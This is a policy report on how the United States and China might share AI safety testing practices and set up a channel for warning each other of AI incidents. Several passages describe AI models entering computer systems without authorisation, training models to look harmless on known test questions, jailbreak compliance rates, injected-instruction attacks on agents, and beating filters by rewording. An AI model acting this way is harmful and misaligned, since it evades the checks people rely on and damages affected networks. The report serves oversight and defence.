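RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses permissive action links (PALs) to support the idea that a country may want to make its competitors safer out of self-interest. RAND also warns that the United States could end up helping China build more capable AI. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss topics such as how organisations manage risk and report incidents.

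This is a sensible place to start, though some technical ideas are also simple enough to share. For example, any developer can apply the general idea that an agent should ask a person before it deletes anything. But showing another company how to train a particular model to ask reliably could require access to its data and weeks with its engineers.

The lessons of nuclear cooperation apply best to AI where both governments fear the same third party. Both want to keep plutonium from terrorists and to stop amateurs from making pathogens with a chatbot's help. Early contact is probably valuable for AI too. American and Chinese scientists had known each other for years before their governments approved a joint programme. If officials wait for an AI emergency to make contact, they will have to find the right people on the other side while it is happening.

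The two governments controlled the nuclear laboratories, but the people who know most about making a frontier model safe work for companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek. The US Treasury can invite the American experts to meet Chinese engineers, but it can't order them to go or answer questions. A company that explains its safety methods may also help its competitors at home. Contact through universities may be easier to copy, because academics have fewer commercial secrets to protect and can meet when officials can't.

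Safety is also harder to separate from capability in AI. A better way to measure plutonium doesn't improve a warhead, but a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a customer or an army. The nuclear laboratories could limit their exchange to guards, instruments and records. AI has fewer topics that are so clearly harmless to share, though methods for testing models are among the more promising.

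AI researchers have an advantage over weapons scientists because they can publish their work. The two countries already share many AI safety techniques through papers and free software, without needing anyone's permission. Official talks can therefore concentrate on what companies hold back.

Exchanges on AI safety will also have to move faster. The nuclear laboratories held their first workshop about two years after the State Department gave its approval in 1994. The delay did little harm because methods of guarding plutonium change slowly, but companies replace their AI models within months. Officials should therefore agree on a list of approved topics in advance and let the experts meet without seeking permission for each new model.

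## What can be shared about safety tests of advanced AI models

In a speech in November 2026, Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times reported. Such testing shows what criminals could do with a model. In May, Bessent had described a different aim. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, he said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting such models. Neither government is known to have shared any testing practices since the November speech.

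"Best practices" could mean anything from a one-page checklist to a set of questions about attacking a power station. An official needs to separate a safety evaluation into its parts before offering any of it, because only some parts are nearly harmless to share.

### The parts of a test

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published an evaluation of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In one exercise the model had to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Nobody was defending the network, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

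| Part | What sharing it gains | What it gives away | Already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger tested for | Agreement on what to look for | Little, unless it names a particular target | Mostly |
| Protocol: attempts, tools, time and marking | Scores that both sides can compare | Little | Largely; AISI's testing software, Inspect, is free to use |
| Questions and answers | The other side can repeat the test | Expert knowledge, and the future value of the test | Some; the most dangerous stay private |
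| Techniques for drawing out full ability | Testers are less likely to underrate a dangerous model | Ways to improve a rival's models | Only the simpler ones |
| Score | A measure of how dangerous the model is | How advanced an unreleased model is | Often, for released models |
| Protections added | Evidence that the developer acted on the result | Clues to getting around them | In outline |

A test score is hard to interpret without the test protocol. Suppose a model can break into a practice network in 10% of attempts. A tester who gives it one attempt will probably report that it can't break in, while one who gives it 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success. American and Chinese testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. AISI's result is also only a rough guide, because a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could plausibly have a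 true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

The questions are much riskier to share. AISI's full exercise, with its solution, would teach people how to break into companies. Sharing it would also spoil the test, since a developer could train a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and the model would then score well from memory. A developer could also train a model to look harmless on exactly those questions.

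Testers try to draw out a model's full ability because a criminal might do the same. Some of their techniques also make models more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. The simplest ideas are still safe to share. AISI has reported that models get further through its exercises when testers let them work longer, and Chinese testers can use this finding without learning anything about a particular American model.

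The United States has decided to keep some of its cyber scores and thresholds secret. Trump's order of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark that would determine whether officials treat a model as a "covered frontier model". According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials fear that publishing the threshold could reveal sensitive information about offensive and defensive cyber operations. That concern is reasonable, because the threshold would show which abilities American agencies consider important. It is a weaker reason to withhold an overall score for a model already on sale, since others can test the model themselves.

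Developers can usually describe the kind of protection they use, but not exactly what triggers it. Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful requests and judges each one independently. A user who tries 20 different wordings has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A rule that closes an account after repeated attempts may therefore matter more than the filter's accuracy. The developer can disclose that it has such a rule but keep the number of allowed attempts secret.

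In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that the two countries start by discussing how to test for extreme risks, including how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave. Singer would not let them share how they prompt a model to reveal sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge they feed into it in fields such as biology. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* is more permissive, arguing that the two countries should be able to exchange the best ways of red teaming for biological and chemical weapons.

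The two proposals are compatible if "ways" means the design of the test. A red team could tell Beijing that it gives five virologists two weeks to attempt a task with the model, and gives another group the same task without it. The team should keep the virologists' prompts and the model's answers secret.

### What researchers recommend

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates four kinds of safety research by how risky it would be for rivals to work on them together. It considers whether cooperation would advance AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

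| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

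Verification here includes checking claims about a model or the computing power used to train it. Protocols, which are written procedures and standards, are the most suitable for sharing because they mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are less suitable because testing for cyber or biological dangers takes specialist knowledge, and because the techniques for drawing out a model's abilities can also improve them.

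Bessent wants to talk about evaluations, but an exchange of best practices for testing would mostly fall under protocols, as long as the two sides leave out the test questions and techniques. The ratings therefore count against his plan less than they first appear to. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that cooperation on evaluations start with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content, or with the general science of making tests reliable.

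The ratings are based on argument and published examples rather than measurements of what past exchanges revealed. None of the 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution, so a Chinese team might have rated the risks differently. For instance, it might have worried more about tests that touch on political content.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which the two countries already think alike. They collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. Two authors then judged whether the overlap on each subject was strong, moderate or weak.

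A comparison of American and Chinese documents found strong overlap on the need for reliable systems and openness towards users, and moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). Both countries wanted developers to test models before and after release and wanted common standards for doing so. But American documents concentrated on weapons and hacking, while Chinese ones gave more attention to forbidden content. Overlap was weak on disclosing information, which makes an exchange harder to plan.

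Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests for abilities relevant to national security and agree on what to test for. They would leave reliability and other ordinary product safety issues to technical standards bodies. This division is sensible because engineers can settle a reliability standard without an intelligence agency's approval.

Their picture of American policy is out of date because it relies heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Documents also show what governments and companies chose to write down, which may differ from how they test. The gap on the Chinese side has probably narrowed since 2024.

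By August 2026, scientists from several countries had listed risk evaluations among the areas where cooperation would benefit everyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Bucknall and colleagues for the list, which also includes some verification methods and risk-management standards. The list is more favorable to evaluations than the ratings it draws on, so an official shouldn't treat it as separate evidence that sharing evaluations is safe.

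Sharing tests may also bring some prestige. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades the capacity to evaluate AI and reserves its top grade for those whose test sets are used abroad. Beijing might therefore want other countries to adopt a Chinese test, which would give foreigners a reason to ask how it works.

### Nuclear questions with secret answers

Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains American warheads, has worked with the national laboratories to test Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers. Asia Society says these tests take place in a Top Secret environment and that no other part of the American government has regularly run classified tests on frontier models.

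Sharing how well an AI model answers questions about nuclear weapons can reveal classified information. Suppose a tester asks a model how to make a warhead smaller. To judge the answer, the tester must know the right one, which is Restricted Data. Telling a Chinese official that the model was correct would confirm the secret, even if the model had pieced it together from public papers. The question itself can also show which step American designers consider difficult.

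A single score for the whole test reveals less, but a series of scores could still be dangerous. If two versions of a model gave different answers to only one question and the second version scored higher, anyone who had both sets of answers and both scores would know that the second version had answered that question correctly.

China already has nuclear weapons, so it doesn't need a chatbot's help to build a basic bomb. But the material used to test AI models for nuclear risks could still show Chinese designers how American weapons work, or leak to a country or group without nuclear weapons. American law also provides no clear way to share this material with China.

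NNSA and Anthropic have found a way to use some of this knowledge without releasing all of it. The agency gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one about nuclear power or medicine. The list was at a level of secrecy that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to see, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a trial on artificial examples, the classifier had caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations with no false alarms.

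The trial was small compared with real use. If it had included 150 harmless conversations, the real false-alarm rate could still plausibly have been as high as about 2%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would wrongly flag about 20,000. Even so, the division of labour could work elsewhere. Asia Society reports that the partners are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

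American officials could describe that division of labour and the published error rates to Beijing. Chinese weapons scientists could then test Chinese models in secret, and each government could tell the other only whether it had found a problem and whether the developer had dealt with it. But China would have trouble copying the protection. Anthropic can screen conversations because it controls the service on which its best models run, whereas anyone who downloads a Chinese model can run it without the classifier.

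Asia Society thinks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers may be the most practical subject for early technical talks, because neither country wants third parties to acquire such weapons. This argument is more convincing for biology than for nuclear weapons, because much of the dangerous biology is not a government secret, so scientists can discuss more freely how to test AI models for it.

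### How China tests its models

China's main compulsory checks concern what a chatbot says to the public. A technical standard from February 2024 describes how providers should carry out the security assessment that the Cyberspace Administration requires. Providers must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set that it should, so a provider can't pass by making the chatbot refuse everything.

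The standard gives foreigners a complete protocol with pass marks, which is more than many American laws offer, but its subject matter is a problem. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the drafters mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024 but removed the reference from a later draft. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, did include hazardous chemicals in its tests, but listed them under "content security", near gambling and pornography.

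An American test for the same danger would more likely measure how much the model helps. Suppose 50 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task with a search engine, and 10 succeed. Another 50 use both the search engine and the model, and 20 succeed. The model has doubled the success rate. A content test would record only whether the model refused to answer. American testers could usefully explain the design of such a trial, since doing so would reveal nothing about pathogens.

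Chinese testing now covers more of the dangers that worry American developers. In September 2025, China published an updated AI safety governance framework. It warns that AI could make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons easier to develop and might replicate itself beyond human control. It also warns that open models make misuse easier, a notable admission because many Chinese companies release them.

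In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested 18 language models for seven kinds of frontier risk, including cyber attacks and biological and chemical dangers. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the results were similar to his company's. This suggests that American and Chinese testers could understand each other, but it is one person's comparison and doesn't show that every Chinese developer runs such tests. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites earlier research that found Chinese developers were aware of the American practice but had not adopted it systematically. The paper examines how the government could extend its existing rules to require such tests.

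China has no single official counterpart to the American testing centre. In 2025 several institutions, including the Shanghai laboratory, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in international exchanges. The association can discuss methods but doesn't regulate anyone. According to Asia Society, the people in both countries who know how to test a model can't make binding promises about it.

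The choice of delegates could decide whether an exchange works. Singer says the United States brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy specialists who wanted fewer export controls. Asia Society is more critical of both delegations, describing the talks as the work of generalists. In both accounts, the Chinese side lacked technical depth. It also didn't help that Washington left China out of a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco a few months later, as Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports.

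### American tests of Chinese models

When the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests a Chinese model it has downloaded, the developer can't refuse, see the questions or find out which answers worried the testers.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common trick for getting past a model's refusals, the most resistant of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American ones to follow harmful instructions hidden in the material they were given.

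These results are useful to a company choosing a model. But the 94% figure is for the downloaded model, so it doesn't show how well DeepSeek's own online service filters requests.

Beijing may also doubt the neutrality of CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. In its DeepSeek report, CAISI measured how often models repeated Communist Party narratives as well as how easily attackers could misuse them. Asia Society warns that the centre's role in sometimes politicised assessments makes it an awkward diplomatic counterpart. CAISI would do better to bring only its results on hacking and resistance to misuse to a technical exchange.

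Fewer such results may be made public. In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its model evaluations while they implemented Trump's new order. If the pause continues, American negotiators may need clearance to share material that CAISI would previously have posted online.

Chinese testers have no such access to the strongest American models. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. The refusal is understandable given Mythos's strong hacking abilities, but Chinese testers must therefore rely on what Anthropic and Western governments choose to publish about the model.

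*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in 2025 to run their own internal evaluations on each other's public models. Each company kept its test questions private and learned something about the other's model, which shows that two developers can compare findings without exchanging their tests. An American and a Chinese company would need stricter limits, because OpenAI and Anthropic share a legal system and neither had much reason to fear that the other was working for a hostile army.

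*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (Tech Policy Press, July 2026) proposes that the United States require safety certification for all models, including Chinese open ones, and enforce it through the American sites that distribute them. China might set up a similar system or rely on the American one. Beijing would probably see the requirement as a trade barrier unless Chinese developers could read the test protocol and challenge a result. Publishing the protocol would therefore help, but publishing the test questions would let developers train models to pass.

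### The risk of helping a competitor

Critics of an exchange worry that better tests will help China build better models. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that an AI channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer trying to create a dangerous ability could use a good test to measure its progress.

A serious objection to sharing private questions along with an automatic marking system is that they could help a laboratory more quickly build models that are good at finding weaknesses in software. If experts had to read the output, choosing the best of ten versions of a model might take a month. With reliable automatic marking, the laboratory could choose in a day and then repeat the process with ten more versions.

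This objection is much weaker against telling a Chinese laboratory to repeat each test 20 times or to report how much computing time the model had. Chinese companies already have Inspect and many public tests of coding and reasoning, and strong commercial reasons to use them, so the advice would give them little extra help. The safety gain could be larger, because a Chinese developer that underrates its own model may release it for anyone to download and can't recall the copies.

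Some tests also make both countries safer when developers compete for high scores, such as tests of whether a model refuses to help with pathogens. These tests should include harmless questions too, as the Chinese standard does, so that developers can't score well by making their models useless to biologists.

### The copying dispute

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba among the six firms. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. China called the accusation groundless.

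The dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. A developer might send a strong model a million programming problems and train a cheaper one to imitate the solutions. Developers often do this with their own models, but American companies forbid competitors from doing it with theirs. Distillation is a safety issue as well as a commercial one because the new model may gain the original's abilities without all of its safeguards.

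Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, complicates testing because testers also send a model many questions and keep the answers. An American company that let a Chinese laboratory test its model might worry that the laboratory was collecting answers to train a model of its own.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A safety test with 2,000 questions and ten attempts at each, however, would take only 20,000 exchanges, or about 0.1% as many. A company could limit a tester to that number and remove the detailed reasoning from the answers. These limits would work less well for dangerous subjects, where even a few good answers could be valuable.

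The two governments still opened their new dialogue less than two weeks after the accusations. But the accusations make American companies less willing to send experts, and Chinese companies may suspect that talks about testing are meant to gather evidence against them. Bessent added to the mistrust after the Shenzhen summit by saying that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, as The Straits Times reported.

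The two sides could avoid most of this by starting with a Chinese model that anyone can download. American and Chinese testers would each run it on their own computers with the same 100 harmless questions, such as finding mistakes in short programs written for the exercise. If the Americans recorded 60 correct answers and the Chinese 40, they could compare how many attempts the model was given, which tools it could use and how its answers were marked until they found the reason. No company would have to open its private model to a rival, and both governments would learn whether they could trust each other's scores before discussing a test of anything dangerous.

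## How to warn the other side of an incident

If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Washington might have only hours to explain before Beijing treated the break-in as an attack. At their September 2026 summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes the channel in one sentence, which doesn't define an AI incident or identify who will answer on either side. Neither government is known to have opened the channel yet. Their armed forces have been trying to warn each other of incidents for much longer, with mixed results.

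### Calls that went unanswered

The two presidents have had a direct telephone line since 1998, and the two defence ministries since 2008. In several crises, Chinese officials either chose not to talk or had no permission to, but the equipment has rarely been the problem.

In May 1999 American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts, although a direct phone line between the two presidents had been set up a year earlier. Bill Clinton wanted to apologise, but Jiang Zemin didn't take his call for a week.

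On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese military airfield. For hours, Chinese officials didn't return calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, even though he was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the plane landing without permission.

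In August 2022 China broke off regular military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post article, says Beijing suspended the hotline. But the foreign ministry's published list of countermeasures, which included cancelling talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea, didn't mention the defence telephone line.

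The line still didn't help six months later. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the same day Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the Americans hadn't created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Biden and Xi agreed that November to restore military contacts, but the two countries' regional commanders didn't speak until September 2024.

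### Notices that arrived

China has been more willing to give notice of planned activities. In November 2014 the two defence ministries signed two voluntary memoranda. One covers notices of major military activities, such as new defence policies, and invitations to observe exercises. The other sets rules for ships that meet at sea, and the ministries extended it to aircraft in 2015. Under these rules, crews should identify themselves, keep a safe distance and avoid acts that look like the start of an attack. In 2015 the ministries also agreed how to use the defence telephone line to notify each other in a crisis, but that agreement did not help after the balloon incident.

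The encounter rules haven't stopped dangerous flying. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. But the rules give officers an agreed text to cite in a dispute, and the two sides still use it. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they reviewed the rules in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, after a similar meeting in Hawaii in May. The talks are part of a mechanism that dates from 1998.

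Neither memorandum requires notice of missile launches. In 2015 the United States said it wanted to add this requirement, but the two sides never agreed on it. China has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement, but it had no duty to warn the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific on 25 September 2024, its first such test there in more than 40 years. The Pentagon confirmed it had received some notice and called this a step in the right direction. Japan said it had received only a routine warning to shipping about falling debris.

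The Chinese notice revealed very little, because American satellites would have detected the launch anyway. It added only that the launch was a test, which satellites can't detect. China chose when to launch, so its leaders could approve the notice in advance. An AI accident would be more like the balloon incident, because it would surprise both governments and embarrass one of them.

### Why Beijing hangs up

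American officials learned to value hotlines from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach John F. Kennedy. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link the next year. Washington has since considered such links most useful when relations are worst. Beijing has tended to treat contact as a product of good relations, so it can cut it off to show displeasure.

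Some Chinese analysts also see a drawback in making crises safer. They argue that if American captains know a collision won't lead to war, they may sail closer to China, and they compare this to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. The argument is reasonable for warships that Beijing wants to keep away, but much weaker for AI accidents, since Washington gains nothing from sending a faulty AI agent into a Chinese hospital.

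Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, offers a different explanation. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes her as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". On this account, a Chinese duty officer may not answer the phone because answering without instructions would put their career at risk.

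Both explanations probably apply, and they call for different remedies. If leaders have ordered the silence, officials can do little except keep the AI channel so small and technical that suspending it would be a weak form of protest. They can do more about a lack of instructions. Leaders can authorise duty officers in advance to confirm that a message has arrived and pass it on, so that neither step has to wait for a political decision.

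The United States has also withdrawn contact in protest. In February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing because of the Chinese balloon. But the Pentagon kept asking for calls, so Washington, unlike Beijing, separated crisis contact from diplomatic visits.

### The November working group

The US and Chinese militaries' Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. It has met only four times in six years, which is infrequent for a group concerned with prompt communication. The first meeting was held by video on 28 and 29 October 2020, according to an official announcement carried by Defense-Aerospace (2020), so UA.News is wrong to call the 2026 meeting the first. South China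 Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* reports that the 2020 meeting took place days before the US presidential election, amid unfounded rumours that Washington planned to attack islands claimed by China.

Cynthia Karras, who handles China policy at the Pentagon, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's office for international cooperation led the 2026 meeting. The Pentagon said the two sides had discussed more channels for managing a crisis and ways to exchange information quickly, but it gave no details.

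The planned memorandum on crisis communication still appears to be unsigned. According to Xinhua, the two militaries agreed in September to conclude it "as soon as possible". A journalist questioning China's defence ministry mentioned unconfirmed plans for the American defence secretary to visit China, which would be an obvious occasion to sign it.

Nothing public about the meeting mentions AI. The memorandum's drafters should still decide which channel to use for warnings about military AI systems, since the military officers and the civilians on the AI channel might each assume that the other group was sending the warning. The simplest rule is to send it on the military line, with a copy to the AI channel, whenever the incident involves either side's armed forces.

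### Getting the facts from a company

People most often suggest modeling the AI channel on the two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open in 1987. The centers are staffed day and night and exchange short, formatted notices, mostly about arms control treaties. Al-Sayed (2026) argues in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that copying them has a weakness, because the government that sent a nuclear notice owned the missile it described, whereas a company usually owns the AI agent and knows what it did. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would therefore need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

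The United States has no such federal duty. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord in which they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January 2027 (CNA, 2026). The controls should keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". None of these milestones requires a company to tell the government when a model does so anyway.

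California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. But the law defines such incidents mostly as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent's quiet entry into a foreign health portal probably wouldn't qualify. Chinese rules from November 2025 give network operators only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents. Those rules mainly address damage to the operator's own network, so they may not cover a company whose agent breaks into someone else's.

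The lack of a duty to warn has already mattered. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health data portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Australia is an American ally, and nobody suspected OpenAI of working for a hostile military.

Suppose a company must tell its own government within 24 hours of learning of an incident, and that government must warn the other government within the next 24 hours. The table applies these limits to the Australian case, counting from 18 June. The last column adds a weekly search of agents' logs for break-ins.

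| Step | What happened | With 24-hour limits | With weekly log searches too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company learns of it | Between day 44 and day 74 | Between day 44 and day 74 | By day 7 |
| The company's government learns | Not known | Between day 45 and day 75 | By day 8 |
| The affected government learns | Day 84 | Between day 46 and day 76 | By day 9 |

Reporting deadlines alone would have shortened the delay by 8 to 38 days, and the affected government would still have been uninformed for at least six weeks. Most of the delay came before the company knew that anything had happened. A company can run thousands of agents at once, and people read very few of their logs. The planned American controls on unexpected access may therefore do more to speed up warnings through the channel than a reporting law, if they work. The assumption that a weekly search would find the break-in is optimistic,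 because a program that looks for break-ins will miss some of them.

### What should trigger a notice

American officials have described what the channel covers in different ways. In September they proposed notices of AI-related national security incidents, according to Lonergan. The summit texts left out the words "national security", and The Straits Times reported that Bessent spoke of "serious incidents" in November. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

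Clearly, the United States and China should use the channel to warn each other of intrusions. They should not use it to report stolen AI models, because they would then spend their time arguing about distillation. Financial regulators are better placed to deal with a market crash.

Triolo suggests a low threshold for warnings: any case in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to a website or other online resource in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold catches incidents before anyone gets hurt, but it could produce so many warnings that the important ones are missed. If American AI agents broke into 300 Chinese websites a year and three of the cases were dangerous, Chinese officers would probably stop reading the warnings carefully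 well before the third dangerous one. The threshold Chan expects avoids this problem, but it would have excluded the Australian case unless the break-in caused serious harm.

Three classes of notice would keep the advantages of both.

| Class | Example | Who must hear | Deadline once the government knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent reaches a network used for nuclear command or missile warning | Both leaders, through the military line as well | One hour |
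| 2 | An agent enters a hospital, a power grid or a government system | The contact points and the ministry concerned | 24 hours |
| 3 | An agent enters an ordinary website and does no known damage | The contact points | Monthly list |

Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders, as with incidents in the first class. Officers who routinely exchange the monthly list will also find it easier to send an alarming message.

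The requirement to warn should depend on which system an AI agent reached and what happened there, without requiring proof of why the agent did it, which can take weeks to establish. Sisson also separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments could reasonably include attacks by criminals in the agreement if a warning might still stop them. They won't give notice of their own spying, so the agreement should explicitly exempt it. Otherwise, each undeclared operation would be a breach.

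### Who answers, and how they know the message is real

The contact point needs staff at all hours, some technical knowledge and a direct route to senior officials. The US State Department already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. Since 2013 the link to its Russian counterpart has also been available for cyber incidents, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The centre could also run the AI channel, with CAISI engineers on call.

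Al-Sayed notes that the format could also push governments to think about technical and organisational questions they have put off. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department already covers AI, according to The Straits Times. It would need technical help, perhaps from the national computer emergency team. Putting the channel in these offices would help shield it from trade disputes.

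The contact points must be able to tell a real message from a forged one. AI can now imitate an official's voice, so the authoritative version of every notice should be in writing. The American-Soviet hotline also carried text rather than speech, partly to avoid mistakes by hurried interpreters.

A digital signature can show who sent a notice. The sender's software combines the notice with a secret key to produce a code, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes a word on the way, the check fails. The two delegations should hand over their public keys in person, because an intruder could replace a key sent by email. Someone who stole the secret key could still forge a notice, so notices in the first class should need signatures from two officers and confirmation through an embassy. The computers that handle the notices should also be on a network that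 AI agents can't reach.

Regular tests of the link matter as much as the cryptography. American and Soviet hotline operators sent each other test messages every hour. If Washington and Beijing tested their link daily, an unanswered test would reveal a fault, or a decision to stop answering, before anyone needed the link. A digital signature shows only that the Chinese or American government sent the notice, so the recipient must still look for evidence that it is true.

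### A first notice

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, who has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, suggests that a first message could say whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A government is unlikely to know much more than that on the first day. If it waits for a full explanation, it will warn the other side too late, and guessing will mean having to correct itself when the other side is most suspicious.

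The draft below is for an invented incident similar to the Australian one. An American company's agent enters a Chinese province's health data portal on 3 March. The company finds out on 8 March and tells Washington, which sends a notice on 9 March.

| What the notice states | What it omits on purpose | What nobody can know yet |
|---|---|---|
| "First notice, class 2. On 3 March an AI agent run by an American company entered the portal at the attached address without permission." | The names of the company and the model | Whether the agent entered other systems |
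| "The company says it did not instruct the agent to do this. The cause is still under investigation." | The agent's instructions and its logs | Why it happened, and whether an outsider took control of the agent |
| "We have found no sign that any US government agency ordered or approved it." | How the government checked | Whether a later search will find something |
| "The company stopped the agent on 8 March. We can't rule out continued access." | How the company detects such behaviour | Whether the agent left any software behind |
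| "The agent copied some records. The company has sealed them and will not use or share them." | The contents of the records | How many people the records concern |
| "Please check for connections from the attached internet addresses and change the portal's passwords." | The weakness that let the agent in | Whether anyone else has used the same weakness |
| "We will write again by 11 March, even if we have learned nothing new." | | When the investigation will end |

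The sentence about government agencies is the hardest to write. The contact point can't send it honestly without asking the intelligence services, which may be reluctant to answer. The sentence must also appear in every notice or in none, because Beijing would read its absence from any one notice as an admission. The two governments could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance that neither will use an accident notice for a government operation.

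If the warning leaves out the software's weakness, Chinese patients' records stay at risk until someone fixes it. But if American hospitals run the same software, Chinese hackers could use a full description to break into them. Washington could tell the software's maker first and send Beijing the details once a fix is available. Until then, changing passwords and blocking the listed addresses offer some protection.

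The promise to seal the records matters because an American company would be holding Chinese government data that American intelligence might like to read, and Beijing would assume that it had read it. Deleting the data at once would destroy evidence of what the agent took. Instead, an outside auditor could hold the only key to the data until the two governments agree to delete it.

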